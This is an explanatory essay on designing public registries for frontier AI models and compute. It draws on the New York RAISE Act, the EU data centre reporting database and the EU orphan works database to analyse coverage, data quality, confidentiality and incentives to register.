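# Designing public registries for AI models and compute that get used

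## What a registry is and what an AI registry would record

A registry, or register, is a central record of things or people of a defined kind that one body keeps in a common format. Governments run registries of companies, aircraft, medical devices and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Since 2023, researchers have proposed registries for the most capable AI models and the computing hardware behind them, and legislators have begun to put parts of these proposals into law. The person or firm that makes an entry is the registrant. Coverage is the share of those required or entitled to register that have done so.

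A registry entry can be useful even when it records very little. A company that registers must name an agent with authority to accept legal papers on its behalf. A lawsuit begins when those papers are delivered, so the entry puts the company within reach of a court, as McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Model Registries*. Registration doesn't require anyone to judge whether the company is well run. Other registries require far more information. Under the EU's REACH regulation, a firm that makes or imports more than one tonne of a chemical a year must file the chemical's identity, uses and toxicology with the European Chemicals Agency.

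An official can refuse a licence on the merits, whereas a registry clerk only checks that the form is complete. A licensing authority decides, for example, whether an applicant may practise medicine or manufacture a drug. The distinction blurs when a law forbids an activity to anyone who has not registered, because a firm that loses its entry then has to stop, much as if it had lost a licence. Even then, a firm can register by supplying the required information, without an official judging whether it is good enough.

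The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains a registry and two related kinds of disclosure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must publish a report on their own websites when they release a new one, giving its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report serious safety incidents to a state office, normally within 72 hours. The largest of them must file a statement with that office giving their names, addresses, owners and contacts, and this statement is a registry entry. No central body collects the website reports. Each developer may fold its report into a longer document of its own design, and a reader who wants the full set has to know beforehand which developers exist. The state office collects the incident reports in a common form, but each one records an event rather than a developer, and members of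 the public can file them too. Because there is no list of the incidents that should have been reported, it is much harder to work out how complete these records are than it is for a register of firms.

The US Food and Drug Administration has one system where medical device manufacturers register their establishments and list their devices, and a separate one, called MAUDE, for reports of adverse events.

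Software teams also use "model registry" to mean a private database of the models they have trained, kept for version control and comparing training runs. Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group that surveyed AI regulation, notes that this use of the term can cause confusion. A developer might well use its internal registry to fill in a government form, but outsiders never see the registry itself.

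### Models, training runs, compute and chips

The kind of AI model at issue here is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. They determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A large model has billions or trillions of them, set automatically in a computation called a training run. Computers run example data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over trillions of words. Developers usually then train the model further, for example by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely.

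A frontier model is a general-purpose model near the limit of current capability. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so several laws instead use training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is the amount above which a legal duty applies. The New York State Senate's text sets it at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total.

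Compute has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. New York's definition of a frontier developer already includes a firm that has begun training and intends to pass the threshold. A capability test can only be run once a model exists, and McKernon and colleagues judged the tests of 2024 inadequate for deciding which models a register should include. They also accepted that compute is only a proxy. A specialised biology model, for example, could be dangerous with a small fraction of the compute that a general chatbot needs.

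Two rough formulas connect these quantities. For a standard language model, training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP. The hardware gives a second route to the same total:

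training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

AI chips are processors, many of them descended from graphics cards, that do many multiplications in parallel. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second at a numerical precision common in training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, the threshold at which a 2023 US executive order required reports on computing clusters. At that speed, the cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or eleven and a half days. Real training runs are slower because moving data between chips takes time. At 40 per cent of the maximum speed, the same computation takes about 29 days.

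For anyone designing a register, it matters that the training site is hard to hide while the finished model is easy to hide. A run of this size occupies a large, power-hungry site for weeks. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk drive.

### Four things a register could list

"AI registry" can mean a record of developers, models, training runs or hardware, and a different party is best placed to make each kind of entry. In the table below, a compute provider is a firm that owns or operates AI chips and rents out access to them.

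| What the register lists | Natural registrant | When the entry falls due | What an entry would hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The developer itself | Before it trains or releases a covered model, then at intervals | Legal name, owners, contact person |
| Models | The developer | Before release | Size, training data, known capabilities |
| Training runs | The developer, or the compute provider whose chips it rents | Before or during the run | Expected compute, dates, location, security measures |
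| Hardware | The seller or owner of the chips, or the data centre operator | At sale, installation or transfer | Type and number of chips, owner, location |

The four do not correspond one to one. A single developer may train many models and release only some of them, and some training runs fail without producing a model worth naming. A cluster may serve hundreds of customers, and the compute provider can measure how many chips each customer used, and for how long, without knowing what the customer was training. If a developer publishes a model's weights, others can alter the model and release it under a new name, and someone then has to decide whether the altered copy needs its own entry and who must file it. Chips can also be resold, which makes an entry recorded at the original sale out of date.

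Each choice of what to register leaves a gap. A register that lists models only at release will miss any model, however capable, that its developer uses only in-house. A register of developers would have each firm's name and telephone number but no count of its models. A hardware register can show where a large run could take place, but not whether one did.

### The 2023 proposal and its purposes

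The best-known early call for an AI registry in the United States came in July 2023 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) objected that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about generative AI models. They proposed a national registry, run at first from a secure office in a department such as Commerce or Energy, covering models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading system. Developers would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities in confidence, but would keep the model itself and the data.

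The proposal relies for enforcement on its last part, which would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. A company shopping for an AI system would then ask for proof of registration before signing, and a developer without an entry would lose the sale. The same rule strengthens the proposal's minimum penalty for deceptive filings, removal from the registry, which would otherwise do a developer little harm.

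The ban brings the scheme closer to licensing than Hadfield and colleagues suggest when they call it a simple process. McKernon and colleagues, a team that also included Hadfield, treat the power to take a product off the market as a feature of licensing, and they advise keeping licences out of a registry. The two positions are compatible as long as the office judges only whether a disclosure is honest and complete. If the office began to strike off models because it disliked what the disclosures revealed, it would be running a licensing system. Hadfield and colleagues call registration a foundation for licensing wherever policymakers later see a need for it.

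Advocates claim several benefits for such a record. The most basic is that government could see who is training the largest models and how fast the frontier is moving. The record would also name a responsible party, so that officials with urgent questions and courts issuing summonses know where to send them. A registry can also help enforce other rules. Hadfield and her co-authors had export controls and restrictions on biological weapons in mind, and McKernon's team adds audits, and incident reports that investigators could match to a particular model. Both groups expect the civil servants who run the registry to learn a good deal about AI, which is plausible, though a small office that files forms could learn little.

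Informing the public is the purpose hardest to reconcile with the others. The Carnegie proposal would have sent filings only to governments, under duties of confidentiality, to protect trade secrets. It contrasted this with the draft EU AI Act of the time, which would have put details of such models in a public database. Secrecy could also improve safety, since a detailed account of how to train a frontier model could help a careless developer build one. But confidentiality would prevent customers, researchers and rival firms, who are often the people best able to spot a false entry, from reading the filings and correcting them.

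Hadfield and colleagues also argued that registration would separate scrupulous developers from the others. They conceded that most or all of those who complied would mean no harm, but thought that evasion would show who deserved a closer look. This works only if officials can learn about evaders from another source, because evaders don't appear in the registry. Under the proposal, that source could be customers who ask a developer for proof of registration and get none. Customers would not expose a developer who trains a model only for private use.

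### From the proposal to the laws of 2025 and 2026

AI registries of a kind already existed in 2023. New York City had been listing its agencies' algorithmic tools since a 2019 mayoral order, and China had announced a national algorithm registry in 2021. The Carnegie paper added a focus on the largest models, whatever their use.

Governments have since adopted parts of the idea. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for a database of "high-risk" systems, but the main compliance deadline for those systems has slipped to December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier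 AI Models*, 2026), and Illinois passed its own law in July. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that both laws have the same basis as California's. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the Illinois law for its yearly audits by an independent third party. None of these measures creates the national model registry in the Carnegie proposal.

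New York's registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to use it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Only firms with a model above the compute threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue must register. Anyone who follows the industry could list most of them from memory, so high coverage should be easy to achieve. It will be harder where the state has no such list to start from, as with training runs on rented chips or processors that a dealer resells abroad.

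Even well-known firms have reasons not to register. Filing takes time, and McKernon and colleagues observe that a developer may also stay off a register to avoid the regulation that could follow. A registry's designer therefore has to get those who should register to do so truthfully, and get others to consult the registry. Most of the evidence on how to do either comes from registries outside AI.

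## Coverage, or how many of those who should register do so

For a compulsory register, coverage can be written as a fraction:

coverage = obliged parties on the register ÷ all obliged parties

A registry's staff can count who has registered from their own files, but they need another source to estimate how many should have, because firms that never registered don't appear in those files. Police can estimate how many cars are unregistered by checking number plates on the road, but few registries have such an easy way to check. Not knowing which firms are missing also hampers enforcement, because the office can't write to them.

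Full coverage does not make a registry's entries useful if they are incomplete or inaccurate. Completeness is the share of required fields that registrants have filled in, and accuracy is how far their answers are true. If every data centre in a country registers but half leave the electricity field blank, coverage is 100 per cent and completeness for that field is 50 per cent. An operator who fills in every field but enters watts where the form asks for kilowatts has made a complete entry with an electricity figure a thousand times too high.

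The EU's database of data centres has had trouble with all three. It is a useful case for anyone planning a register of computing power because it covers the kind of building where AI training takes place.

### The EU database and its first count

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires yearly reports from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of installed computing equipment. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would draw more than a hundred times that. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) set up a central EU database and listed what operators must report, including floor area, electricity and water use, reused heat and data traffic. Operators file through a national scheme if their country has one, and otherwise directly to the database. The first reports, covering 2023, were due by 15 September 2024.

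By 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline, the database held usable entries for 770 data centres, or 35 per cent of the estimated 2,199 in the EU. Both totals come from the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a technical report by the consultancy EY and two research institutes.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share | Reported and known to exceed 500 kW |
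|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 262 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 114 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 39 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 37 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 18 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 21 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 7 |
| Six countries with no usable entries | 173 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 608 |

The six countries were Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Estonia gave ranges instead of figures for three centres, so the consultants left them out. These gaps had little effect on the total, because the EU share would have risen only to 43 per cent if every centre in all six countries had reported. Most of the missing centres were in large markets such as Italy, France, Spain and Germany.

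### What the 35 per cent measures

The duty applies to data centres of 500 kW or more, but both numbers in the published fraction include smaller ones. Of the 770 registrants, 101 were below the threshold and several dozen didn't state their size. (The assessment's tables differ slightly, with one listing 608 centres above 500 kW and the size bands in another adding up to 597.) The 2,199 is an estimate of all data centres, and the consultants found no source that would let them separate large from small. Even so, the assessment's conclusion describes the 35 per cent as a share of "eligible" data centres.

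The estimate came mainly from Data Center Map, a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily, with additional figures from national associations. The directory mostly lists colocation centres, whose owners rent space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. Organisations that run data centres for their own use, such as banks, have little reason to advertise them there, yet these enterprise centres made up 29 per cent of the database's registrants.

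Two unknowns therefore pull in opposite directions. If L is the number of centres on the list, s the share of them above the threshold, and U the number of obliged centres that the list omits, then

coverage = obliged registrants ÷ (s × L + U)

The assumed values of s and U below are illustrations, since nobody has measured either.

| Assumption | Obliged registrants | Obliged centres | Coverage |
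|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure: every registrant, every listed centre | 770 | 2,199 | 35% |
| Known large registrants only, every listed centre obliged | 608 | 2,199 | 28% |
| Listed centres have the same size mix as registrants (79% above 500 kW) | 608 | 1,736 | 35% |
| Half of the listed centres are above 500 kW | 608 | 1,100 | 55% |
| Half are above, and so is every registrant of unknown size | 669 | 1,100 | 61% |
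| 79% are above, and the list omits 1,000 obliged centres | 608 | 2,736 | 22% |

So the published 35 per cent is right if the absent centres are similar in size to the registered ones and the list of centres is complete. The absent centres are probably smaller, which would make true coverage higher than 35 per cent. The consultants expected them to include small enterprise centres near the threshold, and many centres below it had no duty to report. But the list is also incomplete, which pushes true coverage down. The evidence is compatible with anything from about a fifth to three-fifths, a wide range for a scheme meant to inform energy planning.

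A second directory, Cloudscene, listed 529 data centres in Germany instead of 456. That alone lowers German coverage from 73 to 63 per cent.

With names, the consultants could have narrowed the range by checking what share of the directory's centres were in the database. But the Commission gave them anonymous data with locations only at country level, so they could compare only the two totals. Suppose, as an invented example, that 250 of Germany's 335 registrants were also among the 456 centres in the directory. The database would then contain 55 per cent of the directory's centres. If it included other centres at the same rate, Germany would have 335 ÷ 0.55, or about 610, centres, and true coverage would be 55 per cent. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking a catch and counting the marked fish in the next one. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't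 make a centre more likely to be on the other. Here it might, since an operator with staff to maintain a directory listing also has staff to fill in forms, and the estimate would then overstate coverage.

### Why data centres were missing

National administrations caused some of the largest gaps. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. EU coverage would have been 16 per cent if the consultants had closed their count before any German or Dutch entries arrived, so a coverage figure for a new register needs a date.

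No country could tell the consultants how many data centres it had. Officials who ran the database sent reminders, held workshops and asked trade associations to pass on invitations, but they had no full list of operators to contact. This contributed to low coverage and also made coverage hard to measure.

The assessment also cites the fact that colocation landlords often can't see what their tenants' servers are doing, and that their contracts may forbid them to pass on what they know. This explains blank fields better than it explains centres that filed nothing. EUDCA (2024), the European trade association for data centres, accepted that operators already had the general information and energy figures the law required, and treated data on servers and network traffic as a separate problem. Under the rules for the first rounds, a landlord could have filed the general information and energy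 figures and estimated or left out much of the rest. Some landlords were reluctant to pursue the rest. One operator told the Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, that it had thought of sending tenants a general letter in the hope that nobody would answer.

The form put people off. Of 71 people who rated the reporting scheme at a workshop in March 2025, three-quarters found it difficult or fairly difficult. Operators complained about unclear definitions, failed bulk uploads and a website that did not work properly in some browsers. In a smaller survey, some respondents needed more than eight hours to file. Operators got almost nothing in return, because an entry in these early rounds brought them no certificate, customer or permit.

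### Does Germany's law explain its lead?

Germany passed its own Energy Efficiency Act in November 2023, with a reporting threshold of 300 kW instead of 500 kW. The lower threshold requires more centres to report, so it could raise the German count without any improvement in compliance.

The 73 German registrants that were small or of unknown size raised Germany's count, but not by enough to account for its lead. Without them, 262 remain, or 57 per cent of the estimated 456. The same calculation gives 43 per cent for France and 20 per cent for the EU outside Germany. With the larger directory's 529 as the denominator, Germany falls to 50 per cent, which is still ahead, though only modestly ahead of France.

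The act may also have helped by setting efficiency limits for data centres and requiring them to buy renewable electricity, since operators who must meet such targets need to measure their energy use anyway. German entries were also unusually complete. All of them gave a valid waste-heat temperature, against 73 per cent across the EU, although a national form with mandatory fields could produce the same result. France, the Netherlands and Poland all passed 40 per cent on the published measure without Germany's lower threshold. The act plausibly caused a good part of Germany's lead, but comparing countries in a single year can't separate its effect from that of better administration or a more compliant industry.

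### Blank and wrong entries

Registrants filled in most of the basic fields. About 97 per cent gave a valid figure for total electricity use, and 94 per cent for installed power. The few missing values for installed power matter a lot because that field determines whether a centre has to report. In the Netherlands, more than 30 of the 85 registrants left it blank, so nobody can say how many of them should count in a coverage figure.

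An average over entries can also hide which centres left blanks. In the Dutch data for 2024, the Uptime Institute (2025) found that 27 per cent of facilities gave no energy figures, and that they occupied 48 per cent of the reported floor space. A register of computing power would face the same problem if its few blank entries came from the largest clusters. Weighting both coverage and completeness by size would reveal this.

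The consultants could test only whether the numbers were plausible, because confirming their accuracy would take meter readings or an inspection. One test used full-load hours, a centre's yearly electricity use divided by its installed power. The result can't sensibly exceed 8,760, the number of hours in a year, and should be well above 50 for a working data centre. Only 69 per cent of the figures passed. Another test used power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a centre's total electricity use to the part that reaches its computing equipment. A perfect centre would score 1.0, and most fall between 1.1 and 2.0. On this test, 86 per cent passed. Across all the range tests, the consultants judged 76.8 per cent of the registered centres reliable, which they round up to about 80 per cent in their conclusion.

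Unit errors visibly distort the published averages. The mean installed power was 17,075 kW and the mean yearly consumption was 19.8 million kilowatt-hours, which implies that the average centre ran at 13 per cent of its capacity. The medians, which a few extreme values barely affect, imply 71 per cent. A single 12-megawatt site that entered its power in watts instead of kilowatts would raise the mean by more than 15,000 kW.

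Coverage multiplied by accuracy gives the share of centres with reliable entries. If 35 per cent of centres reported and 76.8 per cent of those reports were reliable, the database had reliable entries for about 27 per cent of the estimated total. For water efficiency, the consultants could use data from only 458 centres, or 21 per cent.

The consultants argued that a sample of one in three still gives valuable insights. That would be true of a random sample, but these centres either chose to report or were pressed to by a national authority. The consultants suspected that small centres that reported voluntarily were greener than their peers, a bias that more entries of the same kind would not remove.

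### The dispute over confidentiality

The directive requires operators to make their data public, except for trade secrets, but the database publishes only totals and averages. The wording that keeps the rest secret has become the most disputed part of the scheme.

*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces the origin of the EU rule that keeps information about individual data centres confidential. The Commission's draft of December 2023 already provided for publication in aggregated form. In early 2024 Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed adding the same article. It would class all information about individual data centres as commercially confidential, which would exempt it from freedom-of-information requests. The final regulation of March 2024 contained the article almost word for word.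 A year later a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them that they had to keep the data secret.

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach EU transparency rules and the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam accepted that some of the data might deserve protection but thought officials should decide case by case. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) reported in May that 35 members of the European Parliament had asked for the clause's removal (*MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

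According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission feared that operators would stop reporting, despite their legal duty, if each centre's figures became public. If the Commission was right, coverage depends on secrecy. The first round of reporting is only weak support for this view, since most of the estimated centres didn't appear even though operators had been promised secrecy, but coverage might have been even lower without that promise. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from spotting missing or false entries. For example, a resident or journalist who knows of a large data centre nearby can't check whether it is in the database.

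### Later rounds and a use for the data

Operators filed for a second time in 2025, and the third round was due in May 2026. Confidentiality concerns compromised the second round, according to the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). The Netherlands published its data from that round first and more openly than any other country, which exposed continuing quality problems. In April 2026, Schmidt and Joyner were still relying on the first round's EU-wide count of about 770.

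On 21 September 2026 the European Commission adopted its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* reported that the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to comment. The scheme resembles the energy labels on refrigerators. Under the July draft, the database will give each reporting centre one grade from A to G for energy and another for water, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). A power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.15 or less earns an A, and one above 1.90 earns a G. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027 and will be public.

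An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), kept the confidentiality clause but exempted whatever appears on the label. It also provided for automatic warnings when an operator enters an unlikely number, and dropped the data-traffic questions that had troubled landlords. Each country would have to confirm by 15 August every year that its data centres had finished reporting. But without a national list of data centres, an official can confirm only that the known ones have filed. Both drafts also let smaller and unfinished centres join voluntarily. Their entries will enlarge the database without raising its coverage, so a rising total after 2027 may not mean that more of the centres required to report are doing so.

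The drafters set the grade boundaries partly from the first round's incomplete data. On the day of adoption, the technology trade association CCIA raised another objection in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026). Geography does matter, since cooling takes more energy in Greece than in Finland, and the March draft would attach a document on local conditions to the labels. The Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards and plans to propose them in the second quarter of 2027, according to *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (ManagEnergy, 2026). DIGITALEUROPE (2026) calls such standards premature. They give operators of inefficient sites a reason to stay out of the database, since its data could help regulators write the standards.

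The label gives other operators their first real reason to register. Linklaters expects lenders to use it for green finance and public bodies to use it when choosing suppliers, and a data centre that hasn't reported won't have one. That should attract operators who expect an A or a B. Those who expect a G may prefer no label, unless lenders and public buyers treat a missing label as the worst grade.

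## Why orphan works databases stayed nearly empty

Data centre operators are legally required to report, though many didn't, whereas participation in Europe's database of orphan works is voluntary. An orphan work is a book, film, photograph or recording that is still in copyright but whose owner nobody can identify or find. Libraries and archives hold many of them. A library that puts one online without permission infringes copyright, even though it has nobody to ask. In 2012 the EU offered these institutions an exemption, on conditions that included an entry in a central register, but very few used it.

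### From the search to the entry

Directive 2012/28/EU, the Orphan Works Directive, gave countries until 29 October 2014 to write it into national law. It lets public libraries, museums, archives, educational institutions, film and sound heritage bodies and public broadcasters digitise orphan works in their collections and put them online as part of their public-interest mission. This copyright exception covers published writings, films and sound recordings, along with any pictures inside them, but not standalone photographs or posters.

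Before using a work, an institution must make a "diligent search" for its owner. Staff should check the EU database first, in case another institution has already cleared the work. They then go through the sources that the country of first publication lists for that type of work, such as library catalogues and publishers' associations. Finland lists 25 sources and Germany 229, according to the *Study on the application of the Orphan Works Directive* (McGuinn, Sproģe et al., 2021), written by the consultancy Milieu for the European Commission. If a clue points to another country, staff must search there too. Each work needs its own search, and so does each picture printed inside it.

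If the search fails, the institution sends a record of it to a national authority, which forwards it to the database at the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO). Every other member state must then treat the work as an orphan. The institution pays no fee, and the permission doesn't expire.

An owner who turns up can withdraw the work from the scheme at any time and claim fair compensation for past use. The directive leaves the amount to national law. Hungary sets a tariff, which for film is 100 forints (about 30 euro cents) a minute and rises with each further year of use. Lithuania caps compensation, and the cap was €390 in 2020. Most countries give only general criteria, so a library there can't tell beforehand how much it would owe if an owner appeared.

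### How empty is it?

In June 2020 the database held 18,649 works. Five of the 72 contributing institutions supplied more than 90 per cent of the entries, and the British Library alone supplied about 60 per cent. EUIPO removed the British entries when the Brexit transition ended that December, leaving roughly 7,200. The European Commission's *Report on the application of the "Orphan Works Directive" 2012/28/EU* (2022) gives a total of 7,597 for October 2022, so the rest of Europe had added a net total of about 400 works in over two years. Wolters Kluwer's *The Orphan Works Directive is broken but the Commission won't fix it!* gives a lower count of 6,031 for March 2023, which probably leaves out embedded pictures.

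Coverage is even harder to work out than for data centres, because nobody knows how many orphan works there are. Wolters Kluwer puts the number at up to 1.25 billion, assuming that half of the books and bound periodicals in EU libraries, which a 2001 estimate put at 2.5 billion, are orphans. This is far too high as a count of works, because libraries hold many copies of the same title and 50 per cent is the top of the estimated range for print. But even if the true number were a hundred times smaller, the 2020 database would have covered only 0.15 per cent of it.

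The National Library of Wales and its partners put about 1.3 million records on the First World War online in 2013. The catalogue lists 1,147,339 of them as having unknown rights, and Stobo, Erickson and colleagues (2018), in *Current Best Practices among Cultural Heritage Institutions*, presume that these are orphans. That is about 60 times as many items as the EU database held at its recorded peak. Some may have traceable owners, since nobody searched for the owners item by item.

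### What the institutions blamed

Milieu compared the law in 31 countries, analysed the database, interviewed 13 stakeholders and ran an online survey that drew 87 responses. Of the respondents, 76 per cent rated the resources needed for a diligent search as problematic or highly problematic, and 67 per cent said the same of the time needed. Two-thirds said the listed sources were hard to reach or of poor quality. Some lists included a rights database that had closed.

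Only 24 per cent of the eligible institutions that answered a survey thought the directive had significantly improved the digitisation of orphan works, and half saw no improvement. (The European Commission, citing the same survey, reports that 40 per cent saw an improvement and 44 per cent didn't.) The sample was small and self-selected. In a Wolters Kluwer piece, members of a heritage-sector copyright network object that it leaned towards institutions that had managed to use the system, which would make the results too favourable. The objection is fair, although they want the directive changed.

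Few respondents blamed the database itself. Most who had used it thought uploading worked well, partly because they could send many records at once, although the British Library found the bulk upload clumsy. Searching worked less well because entries have no images or links and many lack a clear title, so owners could easily miss their own work.

The European Commission accepted that institutions had rarely used the directive and that the search was the main obstacle. But it proposed no amendment, arguing that stakeholders showed little interest, that the problems lay mostly in practical implementation, and that a newer copyright law might deal with many of the same works. The point about implementation is hard to reconcile with the directive itself, which requires a search for each work and sets the minimum list of sources to consult.

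### A rule for the registrant's choice

The library's choice can be written as a simple inequality. A registrant who weighs up costs and benefits will register when

B + A + (p × F) > C + E

- B is the benefit that the entry itself brings, such as recognition abroad or a better catalogue record.
- A is the value of any access the registrant would lose without the entry, such as the right to publish, sell or sue.
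- p × F is the expected penalty for going ahead unregistered: the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size.
- C is the cost of filing, including any research the form requires.
- E is the expected cost of exposure, meaning whatever claims, scrutiny or loss of secrets the entry invites.

A registry's designer can adjust any of the five terms. US copyright law, for instance, raises A by requiring owners of American works to register before they sue for infringement. A heavy fine that regulators seldom impose adds little to p × F.

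For orphan works, C is the easiest to measure. McGuinn and colleagues cite a sample of 432 items, mostly written works and embedded photographs, in which the search took 138 minutes per work and the database entry took another 31.6. Stobo and colleagues interviewed staff at 15 institutions in Britain, the Netherlands and Italy and collected costs from several projects. Where a source gives only time, the table uses their conservative pay rate of £12.82 an hour.

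| Project | Basis | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of 432 items | 169.6 minutes to search and record | £36 |
| National Library of Scotland, publisher's collection | 188 hours for 130 to 140 works not in the public domain | about £18 |
| British Film Institute, 5,169 films | £285,200 for staff, resources and licences | £55 |
| British Library, modern literature | 12 hours per item in copyright, including training | £154 |

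The film figure averages the budget over every title, more than half of which were in the public domain. The same budget comes to £224 for each of the 1,271 rightsholders the institute researched.

Suppose a library holds 10,000 pamphlets from publishers that closed long ago. At 169.6 minutes each, clearing them would take one employee more than 14 years and cost about £362,000. Exposure would add very little. By June 2020, only 0.3 per cent of the works in the database had changed status. If the same share of pamphlets each led to a claim of £100, E would be 30 pence per pamphlet.

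The benefits have no market price, so we assume that having a pamphlet online is worth £5 to the library and that the entry itself is worth £1. If the library would otherwise publish without registering, the entry gives it no extra access but removes a legal risk, which we assume is a 0.3 per cent chance of a £500 settlement.

| How the library searches | What it would do without an entry | B + A + (p × F) | C + E | Register? |
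|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search per pamphlet | Keep the pamphlet offline | £1 + £5 + £0 = £6.00 | £36.24 + £0.30 = £36.54 | No |
| One search per pamphlet | Publish anyway | £1 + £0 + £1.50 = £2.50 | £36.24 + £0.30 = £36.54 | No |
| One search per 20 pamphlets, bulk upload | Keep the pamphlet offline | £1 + £5 + £0 = £6.00 | £2.54 + £0.30 = £2.84 | Yes |
| One search per 20 pamphlets, bulk upload | Publish anyway | £1 + £0 + £1.50 = £2.50 | £2.54 + £0.30 = £2.84 | No |

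The lower rows assume that one inquiry to a publisher's successor covers 20 pamphlets and that bulk upload takes five minutes per pamphlet. Some large institutions work roughly this way, using decision trees and requests that cover many works from one collection, which would help explain why a handful of them made nearly all the entries. For a library that searches item by item, registration is worthwhile only if it values each pamphlet at more than £35.

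The "publish anyway" rows matter because the Welsh library took that route. Its project team judged individual searches impossible at that scale, so it assessed the risk for the archive as a whole, contacted a few rightsholders and promised to deal with requests for removal. Such requests were rare. The Welsh library and the British Film Institute each recalled one or two. The British Library had received "scores" over many years, but settled them by taking the material down. Two of the five British institutions reported a threat of litigation, but neither went to court or paid compensation.

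Other institutions keep their orphan works offline. The National Records of Scotland doesn't digitise its collections of private papers, because it judges that the benefits would not justify the cost. If it did digitise orphan works, it would use the legal route, because its representative thought one arm of government shouldn't disregard laws passed by another. The Welsh library's representative thought its war project would have been much smaller if it had begun after the 2014 rules came in. So a legal route that is too expensive to use can reduce access if it makes cautious institutions less willing to publish orphan works without using it.

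### Fear of a returning owner

Institutions often told Milieu's researchers that the risk of paying compensation deterred them. On the numbers above, the average claim would have to be about £12,000 for the expected compensation to equal the cost of the search. Managers may still worry more about an open-ended liability than its average cost justifies, particularly if nobody on the staff has legal training.

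McGuinn and colleagues' own country data only weakly support their suggestion that clear compensation rules helped institutions in Germany, Lithuania and Britain. Of the four countries with detailed rules for calculating the payment, Hungary had 855 works in the database, Lithuania 236, France one and Slovenia none. The Netherlands, with no rules on the calculation, had 781, all from its national film museum. Lithuania had 14 active institutions, about as many as Germany, but it also ran training sessions and published guidance on searching, which may have mattered more than its compensation rules.

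The British licensing scheme is a better test because it removes most of the user's exposure to later claims. It opened on 29 October 2014, alongside the EU exception. Anyone may apply to the UK Intellectual Property Office (IPO) for a licence to use an orphan work, commercially or not, and stand-alone photographs qualify. The applicant must still make a diligent search, which the IPO checks, and pay the licence fee in advance. The IPO holds the fee for the owner to claim. A British Library representative liked this arrangement because the IPO would have to deal with any later problem.

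*The Copyright and Rights in Performances (Licensing of Orphan Works) Regulations 2014* require the IPO to keep a free online register of licences, refusals and pending applications. The IPO's *Copyright* guidance, last updated in December 2025, lists an application fee of £20 for one work, rising to £80 for 30, plus a separate licence fee. A licence lasts up to seven years and is valid only in the UK.

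Managing IP's *UK launches orphan works licensing scheme* reported on launch day that the scheme opened up more than 91 million works. According to The 1709 Blog (2015), applicants asked for 263 of them in roughly the first six months. Demand then fell.

| Period | Applications | Works |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 to March 2016 | 33 | 60 |
| April 2016 to March 2017 | 28 | 132 |
| August 2019 to August 2020 | 40 | 144 |
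| Launch to August 2020 | 222 | 1,074 |

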